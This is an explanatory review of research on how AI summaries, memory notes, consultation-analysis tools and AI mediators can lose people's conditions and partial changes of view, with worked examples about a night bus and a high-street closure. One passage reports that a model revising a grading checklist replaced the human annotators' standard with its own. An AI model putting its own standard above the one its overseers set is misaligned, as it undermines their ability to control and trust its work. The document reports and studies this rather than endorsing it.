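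Most types of distortion and invention each appeared in roughly 15% to 30% of summaries. The conversations included casual chat and requests for information, and even replacing "mushroom" with "tofu" in a recipe request counts as changed meaning, so these figures don't measure how often models exaggerate opinions. Ramnath and colleagues also point out that leaving out a detail is often right, and they call their own rule on missing details extremely harsh.

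Their data on where errors occur may be more useful. The turns missing from summaries came mostly from the middle of conversations. Such summaries are likely to miss concessions, because people often grant a point partway through a discussion and then return to their main view. If the summary covers only the beginning and end, the person may seem not to have changed their view at all.

People also make mistakes in summaries. *Analyzing and Evaluating Faithfulness in Dialogue Summarization* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examined summaries of 150 short chats. It found at least one factual error in 17% of the summaries written by people and in 36% to 50% of those from each of four models, all much older than today's chatbots. Minutes taken by a person are therefore an imperfect standard, and nobody has compared people and current models on partial revisions.

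A second model could check the summary for errors. Ramnath and colleagues tested four models as judges and scored them by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of faulty summaries they caught and the share of sound ones they cleared. Guessing would score about 50%. GPT-5 scored 82.9% at detecting missing turns but only 55.0% at detecting changed meaning, and the other three scored between 47.8% and 51.9% on changed meaning. The researchers suspect that the models accepted more change than the annotators, who applied a fairly strict standard. Newer models may do better, but these results give little reason to rely on a model to detect when a summary has changed "less sure" to "opposed".

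### How a misleading summary can pass

Researchers who grade summaries usually separate consistency from completeness. A summary is consistent if the source supports everything in it, and complete if it covers what matters. A model can do better on one than on the other. In *SAUCE* (2026), GPT-4o produced the most accurate summaries of conversations, but they covered less detail than those of other models. Separating the two makes sense because every summary has to leave something out, and Wang and colleagues object to an earlier scheme that treated missing information as a factual error. But an omission is a problem when the missing part would change how a reader understands the rest.

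In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) built a checker in which several copies of a model debate whether a summary is faithful to its source. One of the 13 guidelines in the prompt is "The summary is factually consistent even if it omits crucial details from document." Another allows a summary to focus only on a minor point.

To see what these rules permit, take an invented exchange between Imran and Gwen, who runs the meeting:

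1. Imran says, "I'm against the night bus. It would cost £90,000 a year."
2. Gwen replies that the hospital's cleaners finish at midnight and some of them have to walk home.
3. "I didn't know that," says Imran. "That's a good reason to run it."
4. Gwen adds that another company may offer a lower price in the spring.
5. "I'd still vote no," says Imran, "unless it comes in under £60,000."
6. Gwen suggests returning to the question when the new offers arrive.

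By the end, Imran has made a concession and added a condition, but he still opposes the bus at its current price. Here are two possible summaries.

*Summary A:* Imran said that the cleaners' walk home was a good reason to run the night bus. Gwen suggested returning to the question when the new offers arrive.

*Summary B:* Imran would vote against the night bus unless it cost less than £60,000 a year, though he accepted that the hospital's porters gave a good reason to run it.

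Under the guidelines, Summary A should pass because both of its sentences are true and leaving out line 5 doesn't count against it, although most readers would take Imran for a supporter. Summary B should fail because nobody mentioned porters, and one wrong detail is enough to fail a whole summary. Yet B gives a far better account of what Imran thinks. A third summary, reporting only that he opposed the bus because of its cost, would also pass, even though it would miss his change of mind. The guidelines allow a summary to overstate or miss a change of mind as long as each sentence matches something the person said.

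The guidelines may reflect the way human annotators grade. Koupaee and colleagues describe a method for producing guidelines from summaries that people have already labelled. Models debate each summary and list the rules they are using. The method keeps a model's rules if its verdict matches the human one and reverses them if it doesn't. One rule that led to wrong verdicts was that a summary should provide the crucial information needed to determine the main topic. If the annotators were told to judge only consistency, the reversed rule, which forgives omissions, would match their verdicts well.

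### What happens when the checks become stricter

An appendix to *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest thing to a direct test of mixed views. The paper studies checklists that a model uses to grade other models' work. The test used 146 summaries of chats and meetings that people had labelled consistent or inconsistent. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a checklist of ten questions, then revised it after seeing 46 of the labelled summaries, to try to match the human labels.

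The revised checklist required a summary to reflect people's feelings and attitudes accurately, but it made an exception for speakers who voice mixed or shifting views. For them, "reflecting one of the views they actually expressed is acceptable". Summary A could pass under this exception because Imran did express the view it reports. The human annotators gave no reasons for their labels, so the exception is Opus's inference about what they would accept.

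Asgari and colleagues then had Opus review the checklist for gaps without any labels. Opus removed the exception and added two checks. One requires the summary to give the final version of any stance that changed during the conversation. The other rules out misleading omissions, such as leaving out the condition that a reported decision depended on. Summary A should fail the revised checklist.

But the stricter checklist also rejected many more summaries that people had approved. Of the 51 consistent summaries held back for evaluation, the number that passed fell from 40 (78.4%) to 28 (54.9%). Opus had tightened several unrelated checks at the same time, and the paper doesn't break down the 12 extra failures by cause. Some of those summaries may have misrepresented a mixed view, and others may have failed over loose wording.

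Asgari and colleagues treat this change as a fault because the model replaced the annotators' standard with its own. That is reasonable if the goal is to reproduce the labels. For a council that wants to know where Imran stands, though, the labels may be too lenient, and some of the new checks look like improvements. The labels don't record whether the people in the conversations thought each summary represented them fairly, so the best way to settle this would be to ask them.

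Asgari and colleagues' main experiment, on security reports, suggests that a model judging reports has to be told explicitly to check for omissions. Without a checklist, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed every report that left out a known weakness, and Opus 5.5 passed three quarters of them. Asgari and colleagues explain that the judge wasn't asked to check completeness.

Koupaee and colleagues use a category called "decontextualization", which includes removing important qualifications from a statement. Annotators found 14 cases among 770 sentences summarising city council meetings, or less than 2%. They used the category only when the missing context made a sentence hard to evaluate, so the figure doesn't cover every lost condition.

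Their instructions include a made-up study of coffee and memory in people over 65, which includes a caution that more research is needed. The sample summary contains the claim that "moderate coffee consumption may boost short-term memory in older adults". This keeps enough context under Koupaee and colleagues' rules, because "suggests" elsewhere in the sentence signals that the finding isn't certain. The same claim would count as generalised under Peters and Chin-Yee's rules, since it is generic and in the present tense. The same summaries could therefore have a low error rate under one scheme and a high one under another.

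A rubric in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) is better suited to partial revisions. It tests whether a summary preserves a claim with its "original meaning and epistemic strength intact", but allows the summary to omit peripheral details. "Epistemic strength" means how firmly the source commits to the claim. Under this rubric, a summary of what Imran said would have to keep any doubt he expressed, but it would have to keep his £60,000 condition only if the grader treated the condition as part of the claim.

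### Notes that outlast the conversation

Some AI assistants keep notes about their users and consult them in later conversations. An error in a note can affect many later answers, and the user's original words may no longer be available to correct it. Suppose Imran's assistant has stored the note "opposes the night bus", and he then says he would accept one that costs less than £60,000. If the assistant allows only one short opinion per topic, it might keep the old note and lose his condition, or replace it with "supports the night bus" and lose his opposition to the current plan.

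No published test seems to isolate this case. The available tests measure whether a model can keep track of a person who changes, but they mostly concern preferences, such as what someone likes to do or how they want an assistant to behave. These aren't quite the same as opinions on a disputed question.

Doubts and conditions can be lost because of the instructions for writing notes. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised models, includes a prompt for recording information about the user in as much detail as possible. It gives "has fond childhood memories of eating fondue" as a better note than "likes fondue". In later sessions, the model also has to combine the old summary with the latest conversation. The emphasis on detail might help to preserve a figure like £60,000, but the prompt has no instructions for recording doubts or conditions, or for handling a new statement that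 only partly agrees with an old one.

*HorizonBench* (2026) separates remembering what a user said from knowing what the user prefers now, and concludes that current models and memory methods lack the second ability. The best system in *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), GPT-5.5 with written notes, scored 79.9% on a test of changing preferences, but its "outdated rate" of 25.7% suggests that old preferences still influenced many answers.

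*PersonaMem-v3* also describes changes that resemble partial revisions, in which preferences grow stronger, emerge, fade or appear in short bursts. It says that a model may need to keep a preference tentative or give it less weight instead of accepting or discarding it. But the researchers infer these changes from what users do over time, whereas Imran has stated his condition outright. A person who reads fewer articles about cycling may have become less interested or may just be busy.

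Two other tests allow for conditions. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) covers preferences about an assistant's behaviour that vary with context and change after particular events. Across four memory systems and four models, it found that current memory couldn't reliably adapt to them. *EvoArena* (2026) builds histories in which a preference goes through up to five updates. It is designed to avoid "arbitrary binary reversals" and to model natural changes, including ones that depend on circumstances. Of all these tests, it is the closest in design to Imran's case. A separate score for updates that add a condition to an existing view would show how often memory keeps the condition and how often the new note replaces the old opinion.

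Scoring can hide such errors here too. *PreCoMem* (2026) includes a grading prompt for an earlier test in the PersonaMem series. The prompt allows only two labels, "CORRECT" and "WRONG", and an answer is wrong if it relies on an outdated preference. This works when someone has switched from tea to coffee. But Imran's old opposition is only partly outdated, so the grade would depend on how fully the reference answer described his current view. If the reference answer were just "is open to a night bus", an assistant's answer that reflected his objection to the current price could be marked wrong.

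*TransMem* (2026) proposes storing a change along with the facts before and after it, on the premise that the most useful evidence is often the update that explains how one state replaced another. For Imran, the entry could read "was against the night bus; after hearing about the cleaners and a possible lower price, still against it unless it costs less than £60,000". This would preserve far more than either short note, but only if the model that wrote the entry detected that most of his earlier view was still in place.

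## What happens to qualified views when thousands of opinions are summarised?

People usually reply to a public consultation only once, so it can't show who has changed their mind. Some of the views it collects are qualified because of an earlier partial change. If Ruth's council asked residents about closing the high street, she would now write that she supports it as long as disabled drivers can get in, and that she isn't sure about trade. If thousands of other people also replied, how much of her answer reached the council might depend on a model's summary.

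Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, point out that citizens' assemblies typically have only 50 to 200 members, while agencies that invite everyone to comment struggle to learn much from the comments. A model can group and condense thousands of contributions at little extra cost per person. They add that it is difficult to do this without losing minority views.

### From replies to a report

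The UK government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI has built a tool called Consult to help analyse them, and the government plans to roll it out fully across departments in 2027. The tool finds recurring themes in the replies to each question, and officials edit the list. A language model then assigns themes to each reply, and officials can correct its choices. A dashboard shows how often each theme appears. Consult doesn't write the final summary.

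The council could lose Ruth's condition when it collects, groups or counts replies, or when it puts the results into words.

Qualifications can be lost before any model is involved. If the form has only "yes" and "no" boxes, Ruth will tick "yes", and her condition can be recorded only if there is also a space for comments.

In the grouping step, a theme can record what someone wrote about without recording what they think. *Consult*, the official record of the tool by the UK's technology department (DSIT), describes a "neutral topic framework". For a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, its example themes include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper". Ruth's reply might get the themes "disabled access" and "effect on trade", but so might a reply from someone who opposes the closure for those two reasons.

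Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, tested the tool on a live Scottish Government consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Officials left the tool's themes unchanged for 60% of replies, and its average F1 score against their corrected themes was 0.76. That is close to the 0.81 that two human reviewers scored against each other in an earlier test.

The tool was much worse at identifying reasons that weren't on the list. It used the label "Other" 47 times, while the officials used it 793 times. It also chose "No Reason Given" 1,086 times, compared with 723 for the officials. Some uses of "Other" were mistakes, and some officials chose it to mark a reply as negative, but other uses marked reasons that the themes didn't cover. The officials later realised that most of these reasons had been in the tool's list of themes before it was condensed. An uncommon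 condition could disappear in the same way, although the evaluation didn't count conditions.

A second British tool, developed by the Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute, uses several models to classify each reply. According to Computer Weekly, the tool assigns a theme to a reply only if most of the models agree. This should remove many errors made by only one model, but it would also remove a condition in the reply that only one model detected.

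Counting themes can hide the conditions people attach to their views, even when the themes are right. Makinson and colleagues argue that policymakers rely more on the ranking of themes than on exact counts, and the officials' corrections barely changed the rankings. On one question, the top two themes swapped places, with the first falling from 318 replies to 250 and the second rising from 277 to 329. That is a small change for learning what people talked about, but a condition can rank near the bottom and still determine whether a plan has majority support.

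Finally, a person or a model turns the counts into sentences. "Residents raised the issue of disabled access" includes Ruth's concern but not the fact that her support depends on it. A model writing the sentence may also leave out limits on a claim, as models often did when they summarised the findings of individual scientific papers.

### Ten replies, several majorities

Suppose ten residents reply to the council's proposal to close the high street to cars. Three say yes and three say no, all without conditions. The other four write:

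- "Yes, if disabled drivers can still get in." (This is Ruth.)
- "Yes, if vans can deliver before ten."
- "Yes, if the council runs a six-month trial first."
- "No, unless disabled drivers can get in."

The result depends on what the council, or its model, does with these four replies.

| Rule for the four conditional replies | For | Against | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go by the first word | 6 | 4 | 0 |
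| Count them all as support | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Count them all as opposition | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Count them all as unclear | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Sorting responses by their first word puts Ruth and the last resident on opposite sides, even though they would accept the same plan. It does let the council announce that 60% of residents support the closure.

The last rule resembles one used in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), where a prompt tells a model to label each opinion as agreement, disagreement or "ambiguous or no clear opinion", and then to take the majority. Each of the four residents has said exactly what would win their support, so none of them is ambiguous in the ordinary sense. If a model still gave them the third label, it would group them with people who have no view, and the town would seem evenly split with many people undecided.

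A better method is to count who would support each version of the plan. The next table assumes that all four mean their conditions strictly and that the other six don't mind the changes.

| Version of the plan | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| No cars at all | 3 | 7 |
| Disabled drivers exempt | 5 | 5 |
| Disabled drivers exempt, and deliveries before ten | 6 | 4 |
| Both of these, after a six-month trial | 7 | 3 |

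If the council's plan has no exemptions, the announced 60% support is double the true figure. Only two of the ten replies mention disabled drivers, so the theme would rank low in a frequency table, but exempting those drivers turns a clear defeat into a tie.

Collecting more replies wouldn't solve this. With 10,000 people in the same proportions, the first rule would still give 60% and the strictest plan would still have 30% support. A larger sample reduces random error, but this error comes from the rule. Some replies are also ambiguous. "Yes, if vans can deliver before ten" might be a firm condition or only a request, and the council would have to ask which.

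None of these tables records Ruth's doubt about trade. Her doubt doesn't change which version she would support today, but it might matter if the council later learned that shops in a similar town had lost customers.

### Voting on other people's statements

Some platforms avoid part of this problem by having people vote on short statements. On Polis, a free tool for large online discussions, participants can submit statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. The *FAQ* of the Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, explains that the software groups people with similar opinions by their votes, without analysing the text. About ten times as many people vote as write statements.

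The software stores an agreement as 1, a pass as 0 and a disagreement as −1 (The Computational Democracy Project, *Votes*). Ruth could agree with "We should close the high street to cars", but her vote would leave out her condition. If she passed, it would leave out her support.

A pass can mean several other things. In *An icon for "pass"?*, an online discussion among Polis's developers and users, one developer wrote that the button serves many purposes and is deliberately general. "Agree" and "disagree" have clearer meanings if unsure people have another option. But a Dutch team reported that people in its trial were unsure what the third option meant and weren't inclined to use it. One contributor suggested replacing it with several words or buttons, all of which would still count as zero in the calculations.

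People also choose the middle option in surveys for a mix of reasons. Some choose it because their answer depends on the circumstances, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Why voting ‘neither’ could harm American democracy*.

Polis reports do draw attention to statements that many people pass on. The Computational Democracy Project's *Areas of uncertainty* defines these as statements on which more than 30% of the people who saw them passed, and suggests using them to educate people and open a dialogue. A dialogue might bring out Ruth's condition, but education would suit someone who doesn't know enough to vote, and Ruth already knows what she wants. The project's *Sparse Matrix* explains that one of its charts uses the same colour for a pass and for a statement the person never saw.

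Ruth could also submit her condition as a statement. If she writes "Disabled drivers must be able to get into the high street" and agrees with both that and the original statement, her votes show that she wants a closure and an exemption, but not that she would oppose the closure without the exemption. A neighbour who wants the street closed regardless, but would also like the exemption, would vote the same way.

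She could instead combine the two ideas: "Close the high street, but only if disabled drivers can get in." An "agree" vote would record her position well, but a "disagree" vote could come from someone who wants no closure or from someone who wants a closure without exceptions.

Some other voting systems let people approve a proposal and put their reservations on record. *Voting Options in Standards Development*, from the US product-safety regulator CPSC, describes this option in ballots on product standards. Recording reservations this way would preserve Ruth's wording, though someone would still have to read it.

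### A million votes in Kentucky

In February and March 2025, 7,890 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county used Polis to vote on ideas for the area's future. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* reports that they submitted 3,940 different ideas. They cast 1,034,868 votes, or about 131 each, so the average participant voted on about one idea in thirty. A resident who supported an idea on some condition might therefore never have seen the statement that expressed that condition.

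Sensemaker, a tool from Google's Jigsaw team that runs on Gemini, sorted the ideas and wrote parts of Innovation Engine's public report, *We Asked. You answered* (2025). Volunteers were to use the report to make recommendations to the county's leaders.

According to the opening of its transport summary, statements "emphasized improving roads and traffic flow" and expanding routes for pedestrians and cyclists. This is unlikely to be wrong because it describes what people wrote about, but it gives little information about how many residents agreed, or on what terms. Planners who later analysed the results in more detail found broad support for bike lanes and trails, but more mixed views when projects needed major tax increases or significant trade-offs with car access. The short summary left out this qualification. The longer analysis could recover it, presumably because some of the statements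 mentioned costs.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because one paragraph can't include everything in a detailed analysis. The report also made the full data public, marked AI-written summaries with an asterisk and advised readers to verify its conclusions before using them for decisions. But it doesn't mention asking participants whether the wording reflected their views. Google Cloud reports that 83% of residents surveyed believed the AI-generated report would lead to a better plan, but residents could believe this without having checked whether the report mentioned their reservations.

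Other projects give participants more control. Planners in Greater Cambridge, England, let people opt out of having AI summarise their replies to a consultation on the area's development. About 5% did, and staff analysed those replies by hand, according to MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), a blog post from the UK housing ministry. An opt-out respects people's wishes, but it doesn't show whether the AI handled the other 95% correctly.

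Dembrane comes closer to a real check. It records small-group conversations and analyses them while participants are still in the room to challenge and refine the analysis. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026), a consultant's blog post, describes this process but doesn't report how often people made corrections. No published civic project seems to have counted such corrections, although the count would be easy to collect wherever people can make them. Beth Simone Noveck, a specialist in digital government, argues in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (2026) that people should be able to contest how a summary represents them, and that readers should be able to trace the summary back to the evidence.

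### Three thousand opinions and eighteen models

The most detailed test of models on this kind of task is DeliberationBank, a dataset that Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*. They collected written opinions from 300 Americans on each of ten questions, 3,000 opinions in total. Five questions were open, such as how to improve tipping, and five had two sides, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone.

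Five models summarised batches of these opinions, producing 750 summaries. Six new people judged each one, giving 4,500 sets of ratings. Each rater first wrote their own opinion on the question. They then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on how far it reflected their perspective ("representativeness"), how informative it was, how neutral it was and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary.

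The raters hadn't written any of the opinions that the models summarised, so a low rating for representativeness could mean either that the model had left out a view like the rater's or that nobody in the batch had expressed one. The prompt was a simple request for an overall summary, with percentages in place of absolute numbers where statistics were needed, and it included no instructions about minority views or conditions.

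Zhu and colleagues then trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict the ratings from a question, one person's opinion and a summary. They used it to score summaries by 18 models, each of which summarised between 10 and 300 opinions at a time. Average scores ranged from 0.550 for Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model, to 0.622 for GPT-5-Mini. That difference is a little over half a point on the raters' five-point scale, where one point corresponds to 0.125. Scores rose as the number of opinions grew from 10 to about 100, then levelled off.

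General-purpose language models were poor judges of summaries. When Zhu and colleagues gave them the same instructions as the human raters, their ratings did not correlate above 0.4 with people's on any measure. For representativeness, the better models reached 0.30 to 0.35. Showing GPT-5 five examples raised its correlation to 0.42, still below DeliberationJudge's 0.50. Part of the shortfall may come from the human ratings, since people probably wouldn't rate the same summary identically twice.

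DeliberationJudge also did much worse on unfamiliar subjects. Its rank correlation with people's ratings of representativeness fell from 0.47 on the original topics to 0.20 on two new ones, school phone bans and flexible working. So a council couldn't assume it would work for a consultation about a high street.

### Who counts as a minority?

Zhu and colleagues found that the summaries represented minority opinions less well, using two definitions of a minority. For the first, they collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and counted as a minority only people who said their view differed from that of most Americans. On whether current US tariffs would help or harm the country, minority opinions scored up to 0.08 lower for representativeness than the rest, or about two thirds of a point on the five-point scale. On how AI had changed people's lives, the gap was about 0.02. The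 researchers think the tariff gap was larger because fewer people said they were in the minority on that question, which made their views easier to overlook.

For the second definition, software picked out opinions whose text was unusual compared with the others. Across all ten original questions, these opinions scored 0.036 lower on average. For randomly chosen groups of the same size, the gap was only 0.001, so chance doesn't explain the result.

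The two methods mostly identified different people, with an overlap of less than 10%. This isn't very surprising, because someone can express a common opinion in an unusual way, and people can be wrong about what most of the country thinks. But a model could therefore improve on one measure without helping most of the people covered by the other.

Both gaps were measured using DeliberationJudge's scores, not ratings from the people in the minority. The judge might give lower scores to unusual text because such text was rare in its training data. Even a fair summary may produce some gap, because a view held by 2% of people will normally get less space than one held by 60%. How much space it should get is partly a political question. But the gap appeared for every model tested, so it is unlikely to be a fault of one system.

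The researchers found no consistent effect of opinion order when they tested for it directly in an appendix, although the paper's abstract and introduction list sensitivity to order among the models' weaknesses. Two models each summarised 500 and then 1,000 opinions per topic, and opinions near the start of the list scored no better or worse overall than those near the end. The researchers conclude that position wasn't a major source of bias. With those two models, at least, Ruth's reply would probably not be represented less well just because it came late in the list.

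### Would the score catch a lost condition?

The representativeness score might be lower when a summary drops a condition, but nothing in the study guarantees this. If a summary called people with Ruth's view supporters and left out their condition, she could give it 2 because the condition matters to her, or 4 because it is right that she supports the proposal. She might also give 2 to a summary that left out her side completely, so a reader couldn't tell from the score alone which error she had noticed.

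DeliberationJudge's scores account for only about a quarter of the variation in people's ratings on familiar topics, and nobody has tested whether the scores fall when a summary omits a condition. "Supports the closure" and "supports the closure if disabled drivers can get in" share most of their words, so a model that scores similarity of content could easily treat the first as a good match for the second. To test this directly, researchers could delete one condition from a good summary and measure how much the scores fell, both from the judge and from people who had set that condition.

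The results for minorities don't fill this gap, because Ruth may not belong to either minority. She might well answer "no" or "I'm not sure" when asked whether most people disagree with her, which would put her in the comparison group. Her reply would share many words with other supporters' replies, so software that detects unusual text might not select it. If a model dropped conditions from many replies like hers, the comparison group's scores might fall, which could even narrow the difference between that group and the minorities.

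Misrepresenting a moderate's view is therefore a different problem from leaving out a minority. For the ten replies above, the summary "Six residents supported the closure and four opposed it" counts everyone but omits the conditions that four of them set. "Several residents would accept a closure if it exempted disabled drivers" describes Ruth well but leaves out the three people who oppose any closure.

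Zhu and colleagues suggest training models with fairness constraints, or giving minority opinions more weight. Giving the three firm opponents more weight might add a sentence about their reasons to the first summary, but Ruth would still appear as an unconditional supporter. Instructing the model to keep every condition would help Ruth, but not someone whose whole reply the model had ignored. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) proposes merging opinions before wording the summary, which could help with both problems only if the merged record kept rare views and conditions.

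The two errors also affect decisions differently. Omitting a view held by 2% of residents will rarely change which side has the majority, but it could hide a serious harm, for example to wheelchair users. Removing conditions from 40% of replies can reverse the majority without leaving anyone out, as it did in the first table. A council could measure the errors separately by asking a sample of respondents whether their view appears in the draft summary and, if so, whether it still has the conditions and doubts they expressed.

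## Could an AI mediator take a concession for agreement?

A council only has to count Ruth's reply correctly, but a mediator has to use it to write terms that somebody else might accept, so it must keep track of more than her position. If she offers to let cars in on weekday mornings, the mediator has to establish what she wants in return and whether the offer still stands after the shopkeeper rejects part of it.

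*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) includes part of a role-played dispute that shows how quickly an offer can change. A person played an online seller, and a language model played a customer who believed the wrong basketball jersey had arrived. Each had posted a bad review of the other. A human mediator asked whether the seller would consider a refund if the buyer returned the jersey. "I would absolutely give a full refund if the buyer returned the item," the seller replied, then added that the buyer should also take down the review and apologise. The buyer agreed to return the jersey but wouldn't apologise unless the seller admitted a mistake. The seller then refused to negotiate further, and the talks ended without a deal.

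The note "seller agrees to a full refund" would have been nearly right for one sentence of the seller's message, incomplete by the end of that message, and wrong by the seller's next message.

*ProMediate* (2025), a test of AI mediators in simulated negotiations, at least tracks agreement over time. A model infers each party's attitude to each topic from what they say, instead of recording a single yes or no at the end. But a party can favour something without offering it unconditionally. The seller's attitude to a refund was favourable for a while, but the refund still depended on an apology that was never made.

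### The Habermas Machine, step by step

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built at Google DeepMind. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. It writes a "group statement" that as many members of a small group as possible should endorse. The members, usually five of them, never talk to one another. They discuss a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 as follows:

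1. Each person has five minutes to write an opinion in private.
2. A language model writes many candidate statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the candidates. The system combines the predictions as if they were votes in an election.
4. People rate and rank the statements they are shown, and the one that does best in their real rankings comes back to the group.
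5. Each person writes a private critique of it.
6. The machine writes revised statements, using the opinions, the first winner and the critiques. People rank these too, and finally choose between the first winner and the revised one.

Suppose Ruth's group used the machine to discuss the high street. At step 1, she writes only that the town should close it. She hasn't heard from anyone yet, so her opinion contains no change of mind for the machine to lose. She first reads the neighbour's point about disabled drivers in the group statement, and her critique is then her only chance to explain in words how her view has changed.

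If she writes that she would still close the street, but only with an exemption, the machine has the information it needs. It also has her original opinion, though, and must work out which part of it the critique replaces. It could treat her condition as an objection to the whole plan, or treat the exemption as optional. Tessler and colleagues didn't test for errors like these, so it isn't known how often they happen.

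The predicted rankings could also work against Ruth. Some of the same researchers discuss the system again in an essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026). They accept that no model is likely to predict people's preferences perfectly, and warn that predictions may be worse for people who struggle to put their views into words. Someone who has half revised their view may be hard to predict for the same reason, though this is an inference. If the second model ranks statements as though Ruth still wants an outright closure, a statement with the exemption could lose the simulated election and never reach her.

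Ruth's rankings would correct only some of this. She can rank a statement low if it misreports her, but she can't add an exemption that every candidate has left out. Because a ranking only compares statements, she might also put one first and still oppose it as a plan. Her separate agreement rating would show that, but the rankings determine the winner. If the revised statement gets her condition wrong, she can vote for the earlier one but can't write another critique. More rounds are possible in principle, though the experiments stopped after one set of critiques.

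### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In one, a member of each group acted as mediator, with some training and the promise of a bonus for statements the group preferred. People preferred the machine's statement to the human's by 56% to 44%. This comparison used only the first round, with no critiques.

Critiques did help the machine write statements that people preferred. Across three sets of groups, people chose the revised statement over the first one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have liked it better only because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran another test with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, but some of the revised statements were generated without them. People ranked the statements generated with the critiques above the others. This is good evidence that the machine used some of what people wrote, although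 it doesn't show whether the revised statements kept particular conditions.

The revised statements also gave dissenters more weight. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. The researchers calculated these weights by placing each text on a line from "agree" to "disagree". Adding Ruth's exemption might not move a statement along that line.

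To find out whether people's views had converged, the researchers asked them to rate a claim on a seven-point scale before and after the session. They then subtracted the share of the group on one side from the share on the other. With three people for and two against, the result is 60 − 40 = 20 points. If one opponent softens from "strongly disagree" to "somewhat disagree", the result is still 20. If the other opponent moves one step, from "somewhat disagree" to neutral, the result doubles to 40. The measure therefore misses some partial revisions and gives others a lot of weight.

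By this measure, agreement rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone was on the same side grew from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement showed no such rise when people only read and rated one another's opinions, so the mediation seems to have had an effect.

People said that their view had moved closer to the group's in 30.1% of rounds and hadn't changed in 60.3%. But in 66.6% of rounds they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the better expression of what they now thought. Since 60.3 and 66.6 add up to 126.9, in at least 26.9% of rounds people must have chosen the group statement while saying their view hadn't changed. Preferring the group's wording is therefore a poor sign that someone has changed their mind.

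Tessler and colleagues say that people may endorse a statement as the fair result of a process, a kind of "settled disagreement", even if it doesn't fully match their view. Endorsing a statement for that reason is reasonable, but a council might read the endorsement as support for a plan. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews several critics of the system and finds they agree that endorsement alone is not enough to show that a deliberation went well.

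### Corrections that few people make

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer platform of the same name that gives people much more freedom to correct the record of their views. Each user has an AI representative that interviews them, keeps notes, and then writes opinions and ranks statements in their absence. The user can edit any of this at any time.

Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through a representative hosted on the platform, only eight had revised one. The others may have been satisfied, or may never have looked. When a user corrects an opinion, the platform can't distinguish a mistake by the representative from a change of mind. It updates the representative's notes for future discussions but doesn't correct what the representative has already said in similar ones. If Ruth added her exemption in June, her unconditional support from May would still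 count in every discussion she didn't go back and edit.

Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a consensus statement, using two AI judges. The method whose statements seemed closest to the participants' views did not produce the most specific proposals. They explain that a statement everyone recognises has to stay close to what people already share, which pushes it toward general language. "Access matters" might satisfy both Ruth and the shopkeeper, but the council would learn nothing from it about exemptions. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* raises a similar worry, that seeking endorsement from very large groups could produce short, bland statements.

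### When models discuss with other models

Two studies of models talking to one another give indirect evidence about how agreement can mislead. Neither study included people, so neither measures how a model reports a human concession.

In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had models debate 50 survey questions about politics and society. After each message, a model labelled how far it agreed with the other model's argument and gave its current answer to the question. The table shows how often a model in a two-model debate changed its answer after the other mildly disagreed with it.

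| Label the model gave its reply | Copies of one model | Models from one company | Models from different companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 100% | 100% | 55.0% |
| Leaning agree | Too few cases | 53.8% | 17.5% |
| Leaning disagree | 1.9% | 3.1% | 1.8% |

Some of these figures rest on fewer than 20 replies. Even so, qualified agreement was a poor guide to whether a model had changed its answer. In one debate, two models rejected the claim that university matters more for boys than for girls. One challenged two of the other's reasons, including the idea that university is a fundamental right. The second model accepted both corrections, labelled its reply "leaning agree" and rewrote its reasons, but kept its answer.

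A separate model then judged the replies without seeing the labels. In the two-model debates, it rated about one in four "leaning agree" replies as "strongly agree". A mediator that made the same judgment would treat a qualified concession as full agreement. However, some of the labels may be wrong, since the models labeled their own replies.

Tone had a large effect on how much agreement the models reported. When told to look for common ground, they strongly agreed in 71% to 96% of replies, compared with 10% to 19% when told to test each other's positions. Yet their final answers matched their first ones in 92% to 97% of comparisons overall. If people respond to tone similarly, a mediator that encourages everyone to find common ground will get a lot of agreement that doesn't reflect a change of position. That is a guess, because people may be more open to persuasion than these models were.

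The other study, *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), measured how many facts drop out of a discussion. Each model received some of the facts about a moral dilemma or a news story, and a starting position. After three rounds, between 21.7% and 72.4% of the most important facts had disappeared from all the models' messages, depending on the model, the topic and which models could talk to each other. Discussion itself caused much of the loss. On news stories, GPT-4.1 lost 67.8% of these facts over three rounds of full discussion, but 19.2% when the models wrote three rounds without reading each other's messages.

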